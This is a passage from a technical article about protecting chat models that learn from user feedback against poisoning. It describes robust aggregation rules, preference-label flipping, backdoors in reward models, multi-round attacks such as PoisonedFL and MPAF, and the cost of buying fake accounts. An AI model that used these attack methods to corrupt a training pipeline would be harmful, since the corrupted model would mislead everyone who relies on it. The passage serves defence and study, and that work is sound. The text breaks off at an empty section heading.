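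Nearly every defence worked less well when participants' data differed. In one set of digit tests using the median, average accuracy under attack was 91.9% when participants had similar data and 52.3% when their data differed. With FLTrust, it fell from 95.4% to 88.3%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that almost no defence is robust when participants' data differs, as it normally does in a service with many kinds of users.

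Researchers often still test the easier case. Shome and Eiers (2026), in *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning*, detect hostile updates by how they change under data compression. Their rule had the best accuracy in 7 of 18 tests and came within 1.7 percentage points of the best in the others. But nine of the 25 participants were hostile, all honest participants had similar data, and the tests didn't include backdoors. Results like these are weak evidence of how well a defense would protect a service with 10,000 varied users and ten patient attackers.

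### Ratings and preference labels

Robust rules need one update per source. A chat service that knows which account gave each rating can compute these updates by grouping the ratings by account, as it does for clipping. Many preference datasets don't record who gave each rating. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates how reliable each annotator is and adjusts the weight of their labels. One of its datasets, MultiPref, identifies the annotators. Another, HelpSteer2, doesn't, so the method used the order of the annotations as a rough substitute, which may have made its estimates less accurate. An operator who may want a robust rule later should therefore keep account codes from the start. Weighting by reliability can also reduce the influence of honest minorities, because an annotator with unusual but consistent preferences may look unreliable.

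When several people rate the same item, such as a video or a standard answer, the operator can combine their ratings before training. An ordinary median gives poor protection if there are few ratings. If only one person has rated an item, that person's rating is the median. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Sparse Voting*, solve this by adding a pull towards zero:

score = the z that minimises z²/(2L) + |z − r₁| + … + |z − rₙ|,

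where r₁ to rₙ are the ratings and L is the most that one person can change the score. Suppose L is 0.01 and 15 honest people give a statement a rating of 1. The score is 0.15. If 20 hostile accounts then give it −1, the score falls to −0.05. The hostile accounts have moved it by 0.2, which is exactly 20 × 0.01. They would have moved an ordinary median from 1 all the way to −1.

Allouah and colleagues build a second rule on this one. It clips the ratings to a range around the regularised median and then averages them. The range widens as more people rate the item. If ratings run from −1 to 1 and L is 0.01, the rule becomes an ordinary average once 800 people have rated. Minority opinions therefore count in full on items with many ratings, while a single person still has little effect on an item with few. Most chatbot answers are unique and get at most one rating, so a chatbot's operator would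 first have to group answers that make the same claim.

Different rating habits also cause problems. One person may give top marks to anything acceptable, while another rarely gives them at all. If each person rates only a few items, the operator can't tell a harsh rater from someone who saw bad answers. Allouah and colleagues prove that adjusting each person's ratings in isolation can't solve this in general. Their full method compares pairs of people using the items both have rated.

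An operator has less information to work with when preference labels come without account records. The main concern is deliberate attacks rather than random mistakes. In experiments from *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), swapping the preferred and rejected answers in a random 16% of pairs halved the gap between one reward model's scores for the two. Halving the gap for a larger model took swaps in 33% of pairs. The smaller model still ranked more than 61% of pairs correctly with 30% of labels swapped, so an operator who watched only ranking accuracy might underestimate the damage. Attackers can need far fewer pairs because they choose which ones to target, as the backdoor planted by Pathmanathan and colleagues showed.

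Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, adapt trimming to this situation. For each pair, they calculate how much a swapped label could change training:

potential impact = β × ‖features of one answer − features of the other‖,

where β is the DPO setting that controls how closely the model stays to its original version. Swapping the labels doesn't alter this number, so an attacker can't disguise a pair by flipping it. The method removes the K pairs with the largest potential impact, where K is the largest number of flips the operator expects. A softer version keeps those pairs but gives them less weight.

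The pairs with the largest potential impact are also those whose two answers differ most, so removing them can discard useful honest feedback. The researchers prove an upper limit on the total error, including this loss and the effect of any remaining flips. The simplest form of that limit is never lower than the most damage K flips could do to ordinary DPO, so it doesn't show that trimming is worthwhile. In their experiments, trimming helped most when the attacker had flipped the high-impact pairs. The proof covers only a simple type of model, and the tests on more complex ones were small.

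Asking several people about the same pair would make false labels easier to outvote. Yang, Lyu and colleagues prove in *Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF* that a learner can still find the best behaviour if it knows the maximum number of flipped answers per comparison and repeats each comparison often enough. In their simulation, a program moving around a grid chose the best action 97.72% of the time, with or without an attack. But the method needs far more repeats than a chat service could collect, since it is unlikely to get even two answers per comparison. With the settings they report, their formulas require about 8 trillion simulated answers per comparison, of which the attacker flips about 1.4 million.

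With account records, the operator can estimate each person's preferences separately and combine the estimates. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) does this with a cautious form of the median, so that people gain little by exaggerating. It also shows that removing the incentive to exaggerate can make the model serve the whole group less well. This is a milder version of the dialect problem, because a median that limits the effect of exaggerated preferences also gives little weight to intense preferences that are sincere.

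### Choosing a rule

A clipped average is a sensible starting point for a large service because it takes little computation and gives every source some influence. Krum alone is hard to justify when users differ, because it can greatly reduce accuracy even without an attack. The table lists cases where another method is worth considering.

| Situation | Reasonable choice | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
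| Thousands of sources, with attackers well below 1% | Clipped average | Backdoors and pushes that continue for many rounds |
| A few dozen sources with similar data, of which several may be hostile | Multi-Krum or trimmed mean | An honest source with unusual data |
| Many attackers, but good trusted examples for every group of users | FLTrust | Groups or subjects missing from the trusted examples |
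| Honest minorities much larger than any likely attack | Median of the averages of small random groups | Attackers numerous enough to reach most groups |
| Several ratings of the same item | Regularised median, or the averaging rule built on it | Slow learning about items with few ratings |
| Preference pairs without account records | Ordinary training, with trimming only if a test shows a benefit | Loss of the most informative pairs |

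Before replacing a clipped average, the operator can test the new rule on a few weeks of past feedback. For each language, region and major subject, the software should compute that group's average update and compare it with the combined result. If the combined result repeatedly points away from one group's average, someone should read a sample of that group's feedback to see whether it is hostile or just different. The operator can then add simulated attackers to the same data, including some who imitate a minority, and check whether the new rule stops any attacks that clipping lets through.

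## Keeping small pushes from adding up over time

Clipping and robust aggregation limit what an attacker can do in one round. An attacker who stays within the limits every round can still move the model a long way over many rounds, so operators also need limits that take earlier rounds into account.

### How a daily push of 0.001 grows

At the example service, the attacker's ten sources can push the model by at most 0.001 a day. If they push in the same direction every day and nothing offsets their pushes, the model can move by up to 0.365 in a year. That is over a third of the distance it would move in one round if all 10,000 sources sent the same full-length update.

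Honest feedback adds up more slowly if people want unrelated things. Suppose each honest update is independent random noise of length 1. The average of 10,000 such updates has a length of about 0.01, but it points in a new direction each day, so much of the movement cancels out. After T rounds, with k hostile sources among n,

attacker's push = kT/n, and honest drift ≈ √(T/n).

The attacker and the noise move the model equally far when T = n/k², which is 10,000/10² = 100 days. After a year, the attacker has moved the model by 0.365 and the noise by about 0.19. With 20 sources, the attacker would match the noise after 25 days.

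In practice, honest users' updates aren't pure noise, because people often agree about what the model gets wrong. The comparison also understates the attacker's advantage, because honest noise is spread over every parameter while the attacker can put the whole push into one direction. In a model with 20 million trainable parameters, the noise along any single direction would typically be about 0.000002 a day, so the attacker's push would exceed it on the first day.

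### How honest feedback pulls the model back

If an attacker makes the model wrong about something people often ask about, honest users will give the wrong answers a thumbs-down. Their updates then push the model back, and they push harder the further it has moved. A simple way to represent this is to assume that honest data undo a fraction μ of the displacement in each round:

new displacement = (1 − μ) × old displacement + kC/n.

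The displacement levels off at kC/(nμ), where the daily correction equals the daily push. If honest users undo 1% of the displacement a day, the limit is 0.1, and the model nearly reaches it in a year. If they undo 0.1% a day, the limit is 1, and the model moves by about 0.31 in the first year and is still moving after that. If only the attacker gives feedback on a subject, μ is zero and the displacement grows without limit.

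Honest feedback therefore protects popular subjects best, and does little for rare subjects or against backdoors.

### How far an attacker can steer a traffic detector

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, calculated how far an attacker could steer a simple online learner that detects suspicious web traffic. The learner represents each request as a point and flags any that lies more than a distance r from the centre, which is the average of the points it has accepted. An attacker who wants it to accept a particular harmful request sends others that lie just inside the boundary, on the same side as the harmful one. Each of these moves the centre a little closer to the harmful request.

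If the attacker supplies all the new data, how far the detector's centre moves depends on how much old data the detector keeps. If it starts with n points and keeps everything, the centre moves by at most ln(1 + i/n) radii after i hostile points. If it always averages n points, dropping old data as new data arrive, the centre moves by i/n radii. Moving the centre by three radii therefore takes about 19n hostile points when the detector keeps everything, but only 3n when it drops old data. Dropping old data helps the detector adapt to changes in honest traffic, but it also gives recent attackers more weight.

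The attack is much harder if honest data keep arriving. Let ν be the attacker's share of the incoming data. Hostile points push the centre outwards, and honest points pull it back in proportion to how far it has moved. On average, these effects balance at a displacement of

ν/(1 − ν) radii.

The expected displacement never exceeds ν/(1 − ν), however long the attack lasts. For an attacker with 5% of the data (ν = 0.05), this limit is 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053. It comes from the same kind of balance as before, with a push of ν/n per point and a pull of (1 − ν)/n.

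The result depends on several assumptions. Each point has the same independent chance, ν, of coming from the attacker. Honest points come from one unchanging distribution centred on the detector's starting position, and all lie within r of that position. The detector accepts every honest point, even after the centre has moved. The attacker knows everything about the system but can only add points within r of the current centre. The bound is on the average outcome, so a single attack can exceed it, though the variation is small when the detector averages many points.

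Kloft and Laskov then dropped the assumption that the detector accepts all honest traffic and added a safety rule. If false alarms exceed a set share of honest requests, the operator restores a safe earlier state and pauses learning. With an attacker who supplies 5% of the traffic and a false-alarm limit of 0.5%, the bound rises only from 0.053 to 0.058. Using recorded web traffic and 20 types of attack, they estimated that an attacker would need between 5.5% and 15% of the traffic to succeed, depending on the type. For one type, the formula gave 15.2%, and in simulations that attack failed with 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%.

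Honest feedback doesn't all pull a chat model back to a single centre, so the relevant ν is the attacker's share of the feedback on the targeted subject. In the earlier small-company example, where 20 of 35 items were hostile, ν/(1 − ν) is 20/15, or 1.33. This is 25 times the figure for a 5% attacker. The formula doesn't strictly apply to a chat model, but the comparison gives some idea of how exposed rare subjects are.

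### Attacks that keep pushing the same way

*Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (Xie, Fang and Gong, 2024) found that earlier attacks often changed direction between rounds and partly cancelled themselves out, which made defences look stronger than they were. The paper's own attack, PoisonedFL, pushes in a consistent direction across rounds so that the effects add up. It aims to make a model useless rather than to plant a particular claim, and the attacker doesn't need to know the defence or see honest users' data.

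In tests on five datasets, the PoisonedFL attack defeated eight defences, including clipping, the median, the trimmed mean, Multi-Krum and FLTrust. With clipping, the model's error rate on handwritten digits rose from 2.33% to 90.26%, which is no better than guessing. Xie and colleagues also tried looking for sources whose updates were suspiciously consistent, but a small change let the attack evade the check.

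There were many attackers in these experiments, with one fake device for every five genuine ones. In a test on pictures of objects, the attack still beat every defence except Multi-Krum and a rule called FLAME when there was only one fake device for every 20 genuine ones. Even that proportion is almost 50 times the attacker's share at the example service. Still, the experiments show that a defence can pass a test against an inconsistent attacker and fail against a consistent one.

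*Adaptive Federated Learning Defences via Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks* (2025) cites this attack as evidence that defences need a memory of earlier rounds. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, had already given a proof. They showed that for any rule that ignores which source sent what in earlier rounds, including the median and Krum, there are training problems on which attackers can cause a lasting error of at least the order of

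δσ²/μ,

where δ is the hostile share, σ² is the variance of honest updates, and μ measures how strongly honest data pull the model towards the best parameters. As in the simpler calculation above, a weak pull leaves a large error. The theorem requires more attackers the longer training lasts, about 28 for a year of daily rounds, so it doesn't strictly cover the example service's ten.

One remedy is to keep a running average of each source's updates and combine those averages instead of the latest updates. If an honest source sends independent noise of length 1 every day for 100 days, its average shrinks to about 0.1. An attacker who sends the same update of length 1 every day still has an average of length 1. Clipping the averages at 0.2 would cut the attacker's push by 80% and leave most honest sources' averages unchanged. However, someone who writes in a dialect the model handles badly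 may also need the same correction every day, so their updates would look as persistent as the attacker's.

### Budgets, decay and a fixed reference

The most direct remedy is a lifetime budget. The software adds up the lengths of a source's clipped updates and stops accepting new ones when the total reaches B. However long the attack lasts, k hostile sources can then push the model by at most

server step × kB/n.

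If each source has a budget of 30 for the total length of its updates, the attacker at the example service can move the model by 0.03 in total and uses up the budget in 30 days. An honest source whose updates have a length of 0.1 can contribute every day for 300 days. Gboard similarly caps how many times each phone can contribute.

A lifetime budget eventually blocks feedback from the most loyal users. The operator could renew it every year, but that would renew the attacker's budget too. A fairer version limits the length of the sum of a source's updates instead of the sum of their lengths. If a source sends one update of length 1 each day for a year, independent honest updates add up to a vector of length about 19 because they partly cancel out, while an attacker's updates, which all point the same way, add up to 365. A cap of 30 would rarely affect the honest source. An attacker who changed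 direction to stay under the cap would undo some of the earlier pushes. The software must store one running total per source, which takes as much space as storing a full day's updates to compute a median.

Another option is to let the effect of old feedback fade. After each round, the software moves the parameters a small part of the way back towards a trusted reference model. At 1% a day, feedback that users stop repeating loses half its effect in 69 days. This limits how far a steady push can move the model and eventually removes the effects of an attack that has stopped. It doesn't reduce the attacker's influence relative to honest users, because everyone's feedback fades at the same rate.

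Decay towards a trusted model also avoids a problem with forgetting. Kloft and Laskov found that their detector gave attackers more weight because it discarded old honest data. A trusted model can preserve what the operator learned from those data.

The table compares these options for the example service, assuming that the attacker pushes in the same direction every day and honest feedback doesn't counteract the push. It also includes a server step that shrinks to 1/t on day t, which has much the same effect as a detector that keeps its full history.

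| Measure | Push after 100 days | After one year | After ten years | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit over time | 0.1 | 0.365 | 3.65 | None |
| Lifetime budget of 30 per source | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | Frequent users eventually lose all influence |
| Budget of 30 per source each year | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.3 | Frequent users lose influence for part of each year |
| Decay of 1% a day | 0.063 | 0.097 | 0.1 | Useful lessons fade unless people repeat them |
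| Server step of 1/t | 0.005 | 0.006 | 0.009 | The model almost stops learning |

The operator should also compare each new model with a fixed earlier one, because comparing it only with the previous day's model can miss a slow attack. Suppose an alarm goes off when the model moves by 0.01 in a suspicious direction. A push of 0.001 per day never triggers the alarm in daily comparisons, but a comparison with the model from 90 days earlier shows a movement of 0.09. An answer may likewise change too little from one day to the next for anyone to notice, yet differ clearly from the answer three months ago.

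The software can also enforce a hard limit on how far the model moves from a fixed reference. If the model passes the limit, the software scales the movement back to it. The limit covers the combined influence of attackers and honest users, so it has to be wide enough for ordinary learning. The operator should replace the reference only after people have reviewed the new model. If the software replaced it automatically every month, an attack could gradually move the reference too.

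The reference can be a baseline of normal updates instead of a model. *GShield* (2025) describes a defence that learns this baseline during an initial phase and checks later updates against it. The defence assumes that no attackers take part in the initial phase. The baseline could also become outdated, since honest updates may look abnormal after a product launches in a new country. With the safety rule that Kloft and Laskov propose, an attacker could set off false alarms to stop the model from learning.

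### Influence that sources have to earn

Budgets give a careful expert and a vandal the same allowance. Resnick and Sami, in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, describe a method that gives people more influence as their ratings prove useful. It applies to recommender systems that use other people's ratings to predict whether someone will like an item. The operator chooses c, the most total damage it will accept, and s, the number of fake accounts the system should withstand. The method, called the influence limiter, then works as follows:

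1. Each new rater starts with a credit of c/s.
2. When someone rates an item, the software works out how far the rating would move the prediction. It shrinks the change if a wrong prediction could do more damage than the rater's credit covers.
3. When the person who received the prediction rates the item, the software compares the prediction's error before and after the rater's change.
4. It adds any reduction in error to the rater's credit and subtracts any increase.

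Suppose c is 1 and s is 100, so Ben starts with a credit of 0.01. The system gives a 0.5 probability that Ana will like a film, and Ben's rating would raise it to 0.9. If the software measures damage by squared error, it lets him raise the prediction only to about 0.51, because a larger change could increase the error by more than his credit of 0.01. If Ana likes the film, the error falls by almost 0.01 and Ben's credit nearly doubles. After seven correct ratings like this, he has enough credit for the eighth to move a prediction from 0.5 to 0.9.

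The harm an account does can't exceed the good it has already done by more than c/s, so s fake accounts can together cause net damage of at most c, however many items they rate and however few honest raters there are. Raters gain the most influence by rating honestly.

The drawback is that the system partly ignores honest newcomers. Resnick and Sami proved that the information it discards from each honest rater is at most on the order of log(s/c), or about log s if c is fixed. The bound is logarithmic because correct ratings multiply a rater's credit. If there were 1,000 fake accounts instead of 100, Ben would start with a tenth of the credit but need only about four more correct ratings to make up the difference.

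Resnick and Sami also proved that any recommender with the same guarantee must discard about this much information in the worst case. An informed rater and a random guesser look alike until they have rated many items, so a system that limits the guesser must also limit the informed rater. The loss grows slowly but without limit as the number of fake accounts increases, so no useful recommender can withstand an unlimited number of them.

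The third step would be hard for a chat service, since most answers never get a second rating. The operator could instead check whether a source's past updates reduced the model's error on trusted examples. This check would favour people who agree with whoever wrote the examples, as FLTrust does.

*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2016) presents a protocol that doesn't need everyone to agree on what is good. In each round, two users have a chance to interact, and the protocol decides whether they should. It keeps a trust level for every pair of users. All pairs start with full trust, and a learning algorithm gradually raises or lowers it based on how interactions turn out. The protocol also works for recommendations, where one side of the pair is a film or a restaurant.

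Christiano compares the honest users' results with what they would have achieved by dealing only with one another. Over an average of k interactions per user, each dishonest user adds a loss of at most the order of

ρk^(2/3),

where ρ is the most that a user can gain or lose in one interaction. If people interact 1,000 times as often, the bound on the damage is only 100 times as large. Christiano also proved that no protocol can reduce the loss below the order of ρk^(1/2).

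The guarantee holds for every group of honest users at the same time, including groups with incompatible tastes. Speakers of a minority dialect, for example, could learn to trust one another's recommendations even if the majority disagreed with them. A single shared chat model can't do this because everyone receives the same parameters. Christiano calls the protocol far from practical. With plausible settings, it could take tens of thousands of interactions per user. It also needs verified identities because the bound is too weak to discourage someone from creating many fake ones.

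Operators can also use track records in a simpler way. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022), Ju, Xu and colleagues trained a small model to tell safe messages from unsafe ones, using labels from "helpers" and "trolls". They simulated the trolls by changing labels in real data. Half the users were trolls, who mislabeled messages 80% of the time, and each user supplied about ten messages.

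The researchers split the messages into groups and predicted the labels in each group with a model trained on the other groups. They removed users whose labels disagreed with the predictions too often, then removed suspicious labels from the remaining users. This reduced the final model's error rate from 31% to 12%. Judging each label separately reduced it only to 19%, and removing whole users without checking individual labels reduced it to 23%. If the researchers had known which labels were wrong, they could have reached 8%.

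The same method failed against trolls who submitted only unsafe messages that were hard to recognise and marked them all as safe. Filtering raised the error rate from 21% to 28% against these trolls. When there were no trolls, it raised the error rate from 4% to 5% because it removed some honest labels.

Considering each user's other messages also helped Ju and colleagues identify the bad messages among 527 from public conversations with Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3. They didn't study what happens when a model repeatedly learns from filtered feedback, as an online learner does. If a slow attack has already changed such a model, its predictions may mark honest users as trolls.

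### Behaving well first and attacking later

A track record shows only how a source has behaved so far. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) notes that economists have long recognized that someone may profit from building a false reputation. An attacker could build up trust and then use all of it to support one false claim.

The running averages that Karimireddy and colleagues propose are vulnerable to attackers who behave normally at first. Suppose an attacker sends ordinary updates for 90 days and hostile ones for the next ten. The hostile part of the 100-day average has a length of only 0.1, about the same as an honest source's noise. Dorfman, Yehya and Levy (2024), in *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning*, designed a method for participants who switch between honest and hostile behaviour. It uses randomly chosen windows of data that are usually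 very short, so old behaviour has little effect on how it treats new updates. The method works almost as well as methods for fixed attackers if switches occur in no more than about √T of T rounds, or roughly 19 days in a year of daily rounds. But the proof assumes that all participants draw on the same kind of data, which users of a chat service don't.

The influence limiter handles this problem better. In the earlier example, Ben's credit reached about 0.63 after seven correct ratings, but only because he had already reduced the system's error by 0.62. If he then used all his credit to do harm, the net damage would be 0.01, the same as if he had attacked on the first day. He can't earn credit by copying others, because their ratings have already moved the prediction. He also gains nothing by using one fake account to make a prediction worse and another to correct it, because the first loses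 as much credit as the second gains.

This answer depends on treating all errors as interchangeable. An attacker could gain credit by rating popular films and use it to promote a fraudulent investment, which would do far more harm than the film ratings did good. Keeping separate credit for each subject and counting errors on high-stakes subjects more heavily would both help. Resnick and Sami also acknowledge that their method counts only the immediate damage to a prediction, not the way a rating may mislead later predictions. This omission is serious for an online learner, because feedback changes the model for everyone who uses it afterwards.

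A cautious operator can start new sources below the ordinary limit and gradually raise them to it, but never above it. At the example service, new sources could start with a clipping threshold of 0.1 and reach 1 after several months of useful feedback. Ten new hostile accounts could then push the model by only 0.0001 a day. Ten that had waited to reach the full threshold could push it by 0.001 a day, the same as under the original rule. With a lifetime budget of 30 as well, the useful feedback an attacker gave to raise the threshold would use up part of the budget for the attack.

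## When one attacker runs many accounts

An attacker can get around any limit on each account's influence by opening more accounts. Requiring accounts to earn their influence helps, but only against a fixed number of fake accounts, which security researchers call Sybil identities.

### Why a service can't simply count people

Douceur (2002) concluded in *The Sybil Attack* that without a trusted authority to vouch for identities, one party on a network can always appear as several, except under unrealistic conditions. The only direct way for a computer to prove that two accounts have different owners is to set a task that one owner could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles at the same moment.

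Tests of this kind have two weaknesses. First, attackers may own better equipment than honest users. If an attacker has ρ times the computing power of the weakest honest user, any puzzle that this user can solve in time lets the attacker pass as ρ people. Second, everyone has to take the test at once. Otherwise the attacker can reuse the same computer to pass it again under another name. Chat services let people sign up whenever they like, so a puzzle that takes ten minutes would let one computer open 144 accounts a day.

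Asking existing users to vouch for new ones doesn't solve the problem. If a service admits anyone whom q accounts vouch for, an attacker with q accounts can use them to vouch for an unlimited number of others.

Douceur wrote about networks without a central operator, whereas a chatbot company could act as the trusted authority those networks lack. But Yu points out in *Sybil Defenses via Social Networks* that central services are just as exposed unless they can tie accounts to human beings, which usually means collecting private information. Most services ask for something easier to collect, such as a phone number. The number of accounts an attacker can run then depends mainly on the price of getting more of them.

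### A thousand fake sources

Suppose the attacker controls 1,000 of the example service's 10,000 sources instead of ten. The largest push in one round becomes

1 × (1,000 × 1)/10,000 = 0.1,

which is 100 times the earlier figure of 0.001 and about ten times the typical length of the honest noise. If honest users undo 1% of the displacement each day, the model now settles 10 away from where it should be instead of 0.1.

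Robust aggregation also weakens. Among 10,000 sources, ten hostile ones can shift the median of a parameter by about 0.00125 standard deviations of the honest values, 1,000 can shift it by 0.14, and 4,000 can shift it by 0.97. With 5,001, the attacker has a majority and can set the median to any number. Clipping still limits the daily change, but only to about 0.5, and a model that moved that far towards an attacker's goal every day would soon stop being useful.

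A lifetime budget doesn't stop someone who replaces used-up accounts. If each source has a budget of B, pushing the model a total distance D takes

accounts = D × n/B, rounded up.

With B = 30 and n = 10,000, an attacker needs 334 accounts to move the model by 1, and can open them a few at a time.

### What the accounts cost

An operator can work out what an attack would cost under any of these limits by multiplying the number of accounts it needs by the cost of each one. The best figures for phone checks come from an index of text-message verification services, which receive a website's sign-up code on a customer's behalf. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) introduced the index, which tracks daily prices for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries. According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, the average price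 of a verification in the year to July 2025 was $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards cost more and buyers face photo ID rules.

| What the attacker wants at the example service | Accounts | At $0.10 | At $0.26 | At $4.93 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hostile items in one day, with a quota of five | 20 | $2 | $5.20 | $98.60 |
| A total push of 1, with a lifetime budget of 30 | 334 | $33 | $87 | $1,647 |
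| A push of 0.1 a day | 1,000 | $100 | $260 | $4,930 |
| A majority over 10,000 honest sources | 10,001 | $1,000 | $2,600 | $49,305 |

These are minimum costs, because an attacker also needs internet addresses, software to run the accounts and replacements for any that the operator closes. Some codes also fail. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large seller and over 90% with another. If a buyer had to pay for failures, the 21% rate would raise the effective price from $0.26 to about $1.24. Prices also vary by platform, from $0.08 for Meta to $1.02 for WhatsApp. Even so, most of the sums in the table would be small for a company that wanted a chatbot to recommend its products.

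An attacker can buy accounts from countries where they are cheaper, unless the operator ties accounts to countries. The Cambridge team found that before national elections, prices rose by 12% for Telegram accounts and 15% for WhatsApp accounts. They found no such rise for Facebook or Instagram, where someone can register an account in one country and use it in another.

Prices also matter in the dispute over whether large federated systems need robust aggregation. Shejwalkar and colleagues argued that attackers could control very few devices, partly because each phone costs about $25. Cao and Gong (2022) replied in *MPAF* that attackers don't need to buy phones, because one computer can imitate many of them in software. These fake phones hold no genuine data, so the attack they designed doesn't need any. The attacker picks a useless model, such as one with random parameters. In each round,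 every fake phone subtracts the current model's parameters from the useless model's, multiplies the difference by a large number and sends the result. All these updates push toward the same useless model, so their effects add up from round to round.

In tests with 1,000 genuine devices and a server that simply averaged their updates, adding ten fake devices made the model no more accurate than guessing. With 100 fakes, the attack cut accuracy by 32% on a task that sorts shoppers into types, even though the server used a trimmed mean and knew exactly how many values to trim. Two simpler attacks reduced accuracy by at most 4%. In a test on pictures of clothing, Cao and Gong clipped the updates before trimming. The best accuracy they could reach was 68% under attack, compared with 85% without an attack.

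These results don't show that Gboard is in danger. Imitating a tenth of the phones behind its Spanish model would take about 420,000 fakes, and each would have to get past Google's checks. The attack also ruins the model rather than teaching it a particular claim, so the operator would notice before release. But for a smaller service with free accounts, it is realistic to test what happens when 10% of accounts are fake.

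### Automated responses to a health consultation

The best-documented recent case of mass automated feedback involved a government consultation rather than a model. In late 2023, the British health department asked the public about new restrictions on tobacco and vapes. It received 118,756 responses and attributed 90,835 of them to automated programs, according to the UK government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024).

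Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore examined those responses in a paper for the journal *Tobacco Control* in October 2026. The University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) describes the paper as the first peer-reviewed evidence of such interference in a formal public health consultation. According to Bot Mutiny's news report on the paper, *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026), 81.3% of people would have appeared to oppose restrictions on disposable vapes if every response had been counted. After the department removed the suspect responses, 79.6% supported the restrictions.

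Maani and Gilmore do not identify the technology used to send the suspect responses. The Guardian called the senders AI bots, but the task didn't require AI, since every suspect response consisted only of ticked boxes and all but two answered just three questions. Officials noticed that the responses didn't follow the order in which a person fills in the form. Many were duplicates, sent in quick succession from a few IP addresses. Maani and Gilmore don't know who sent the responses, and they could not check the classification of these responses as suspect because the department refused to release the technical records. Vaping news sites had made a similar allegation against the other side, claiming that 255,000 fake anti-vaping comments on proposed flavour rules came from four IP addresses, as relayed by Tobacco Reporter (2024).

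A thumbs-up, much like a ticked box, contains no writing that could reveal a fake. The British officials succeeded because the sender was careless about timing and addresses. A more careful sender could have spread the responses over weeks and thousands of addresses.

Fluent writing is now weak evidence that an account belongs to a real person. As early as 2023, Yang and Menczer found over a thousand fake Twitter accounts that used ChatGPT to write posts and reply to one another. According to the Observatory on Social Media's *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, the accounts were exposed by their coordination, while software for recognising AI-written text could not distinguish them from human accounts. More recently, a Californian air-quality agency became suspicious of emails about a proposed rule. Planning Magazine reports that the agency contacted a few of the senders,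 and three of the five who replied denied having written. Five replies are too few to show how many emails were fake, and the agency never established whether AI wrote them. Still, asking people directly whether they sent the feedback is a useful check that few feedback systems include.

### Making each identity harder to get

An operator can make each account more expensive for an attacker to get. The usual checks all require something assumed to be scarce, but sellers have found ways to supply most of these things.

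| Check | It works if | How an attacker gets round it |
|---|---|---|
| Phone number | One person can't get many numbers | Buys sign-up codes |
| Payment card | One person can't get many cards | Uses prepaid, virtual or stolen cards |
| Identity document | The checker spots forged and borrowed papers | Buys accounts that have already passed |
| Account age | The attacker didn't plan ahead | Opens accounts early and waits, or buys old ones |
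| Personhood credential | Each person gets one and doesn't lend it | Rents credentials from other people |

Obstacles that are cheap to bypass deter only casual attackers. Yu noted in 2011 that people would solve 1,000 CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to tell humans from programs, for a few dollars. Operators have some control over how much it costs to pass a phone check. Sellers often use virtual numbers, but these carry a mark that identifies the provider, and many platforms have learned to reject them. This pushes attackers towards physical SIM cards, which cost more.

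Document checks are stronger, but an attacker can buy accounts that have already passed them. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* describes a site selling TikTok accounts advertised as having passed China's real-name registration. Another seller charges between £5 and €300 for Google advertising accounts with an established reputation. If an account that had passed a document check cost $20, a push of 0.1 a day at the example service would cost $20,000, which would deter vandals but not every business or government.

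Requiring accounts to be 90 days old before their feedback counts barely changes what an attacker pays, but it makes the attacker wait. The delay prevents an attacker from reacting immediately to the news and gives the operator three months to notice 1,000 unusual registrations.

Personhood credentials are meant to let someone prove they are a unique human without revealing who they are. An issuer, such as a government office, checks each applicant once and gives them a digital key. The person's device uses the key to prove to the chat service that it holds a valid credential. The proof produces a code that is the same every time for that service but different for every other service. The service can therefore apply a quota or lifetime budget to the code without learning the person's name, and two services can't combine their records by comparing codes.

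The issuer is the trusted authority that Douceur's argument calls for. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that trusted certification is the only approach that could eliminate Sybil attacks completely, but that Douceur gives no method for ensuring that each person gets only one certificate. If a service accepts five issuers that don't compare their lists, one person can hold five credentials. The cryptography also doesn't stop people from renting out their credentials. An account then costs whatever a stranger will accept for lending one, which could be low in poor countries.

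### Using friendships to find fake accounts

Anyone can open 1,000 accounts, but persuading 1,000 honest people to vouch for them is much harder. *SybilGuard* (Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2006) uses this difference as the basis for a defence. It needs a network in which a link means that two people trust each other in real life. An attacker can link fake accounts to one another freely but has to deceive an honest person to gain each link to the rest of the network, so a large group of fakes is connected to the honest part by relatively few links.

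Yu, Gibbons and colleagues improved the method in *SybilLimit*. An honest account and the account being checked each send out many random walks, which move from friend to friend for a fixed number of steps. The account being checked can pass only if one of its walks ends on the same link as one of the honest account's walks. Suppose 9,000 honest people share 45,000 friendships and each walk has ten steps. If the attacker has ten links to honest people, about 0.1% of honest people's walks reach fake accounts, and this rises to about 10% if the attacker has 1,000 links.

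The number of fakes that pass grows with the number of links the attacker obtains, not with the number of accounts. Yu explains that such methods must let in at least roughly one fake per link, because a few extra accounts don't visibly change the network's shape. These methods assume that honest people form one well-connected network, so a small language community with few outside friendships could look like a cluster of fakes. Most chat assistants have no network of friends to examine, so the operator would have to ask users whom they know to decide whether to count their ratings.

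### Looking for accounts that act alike

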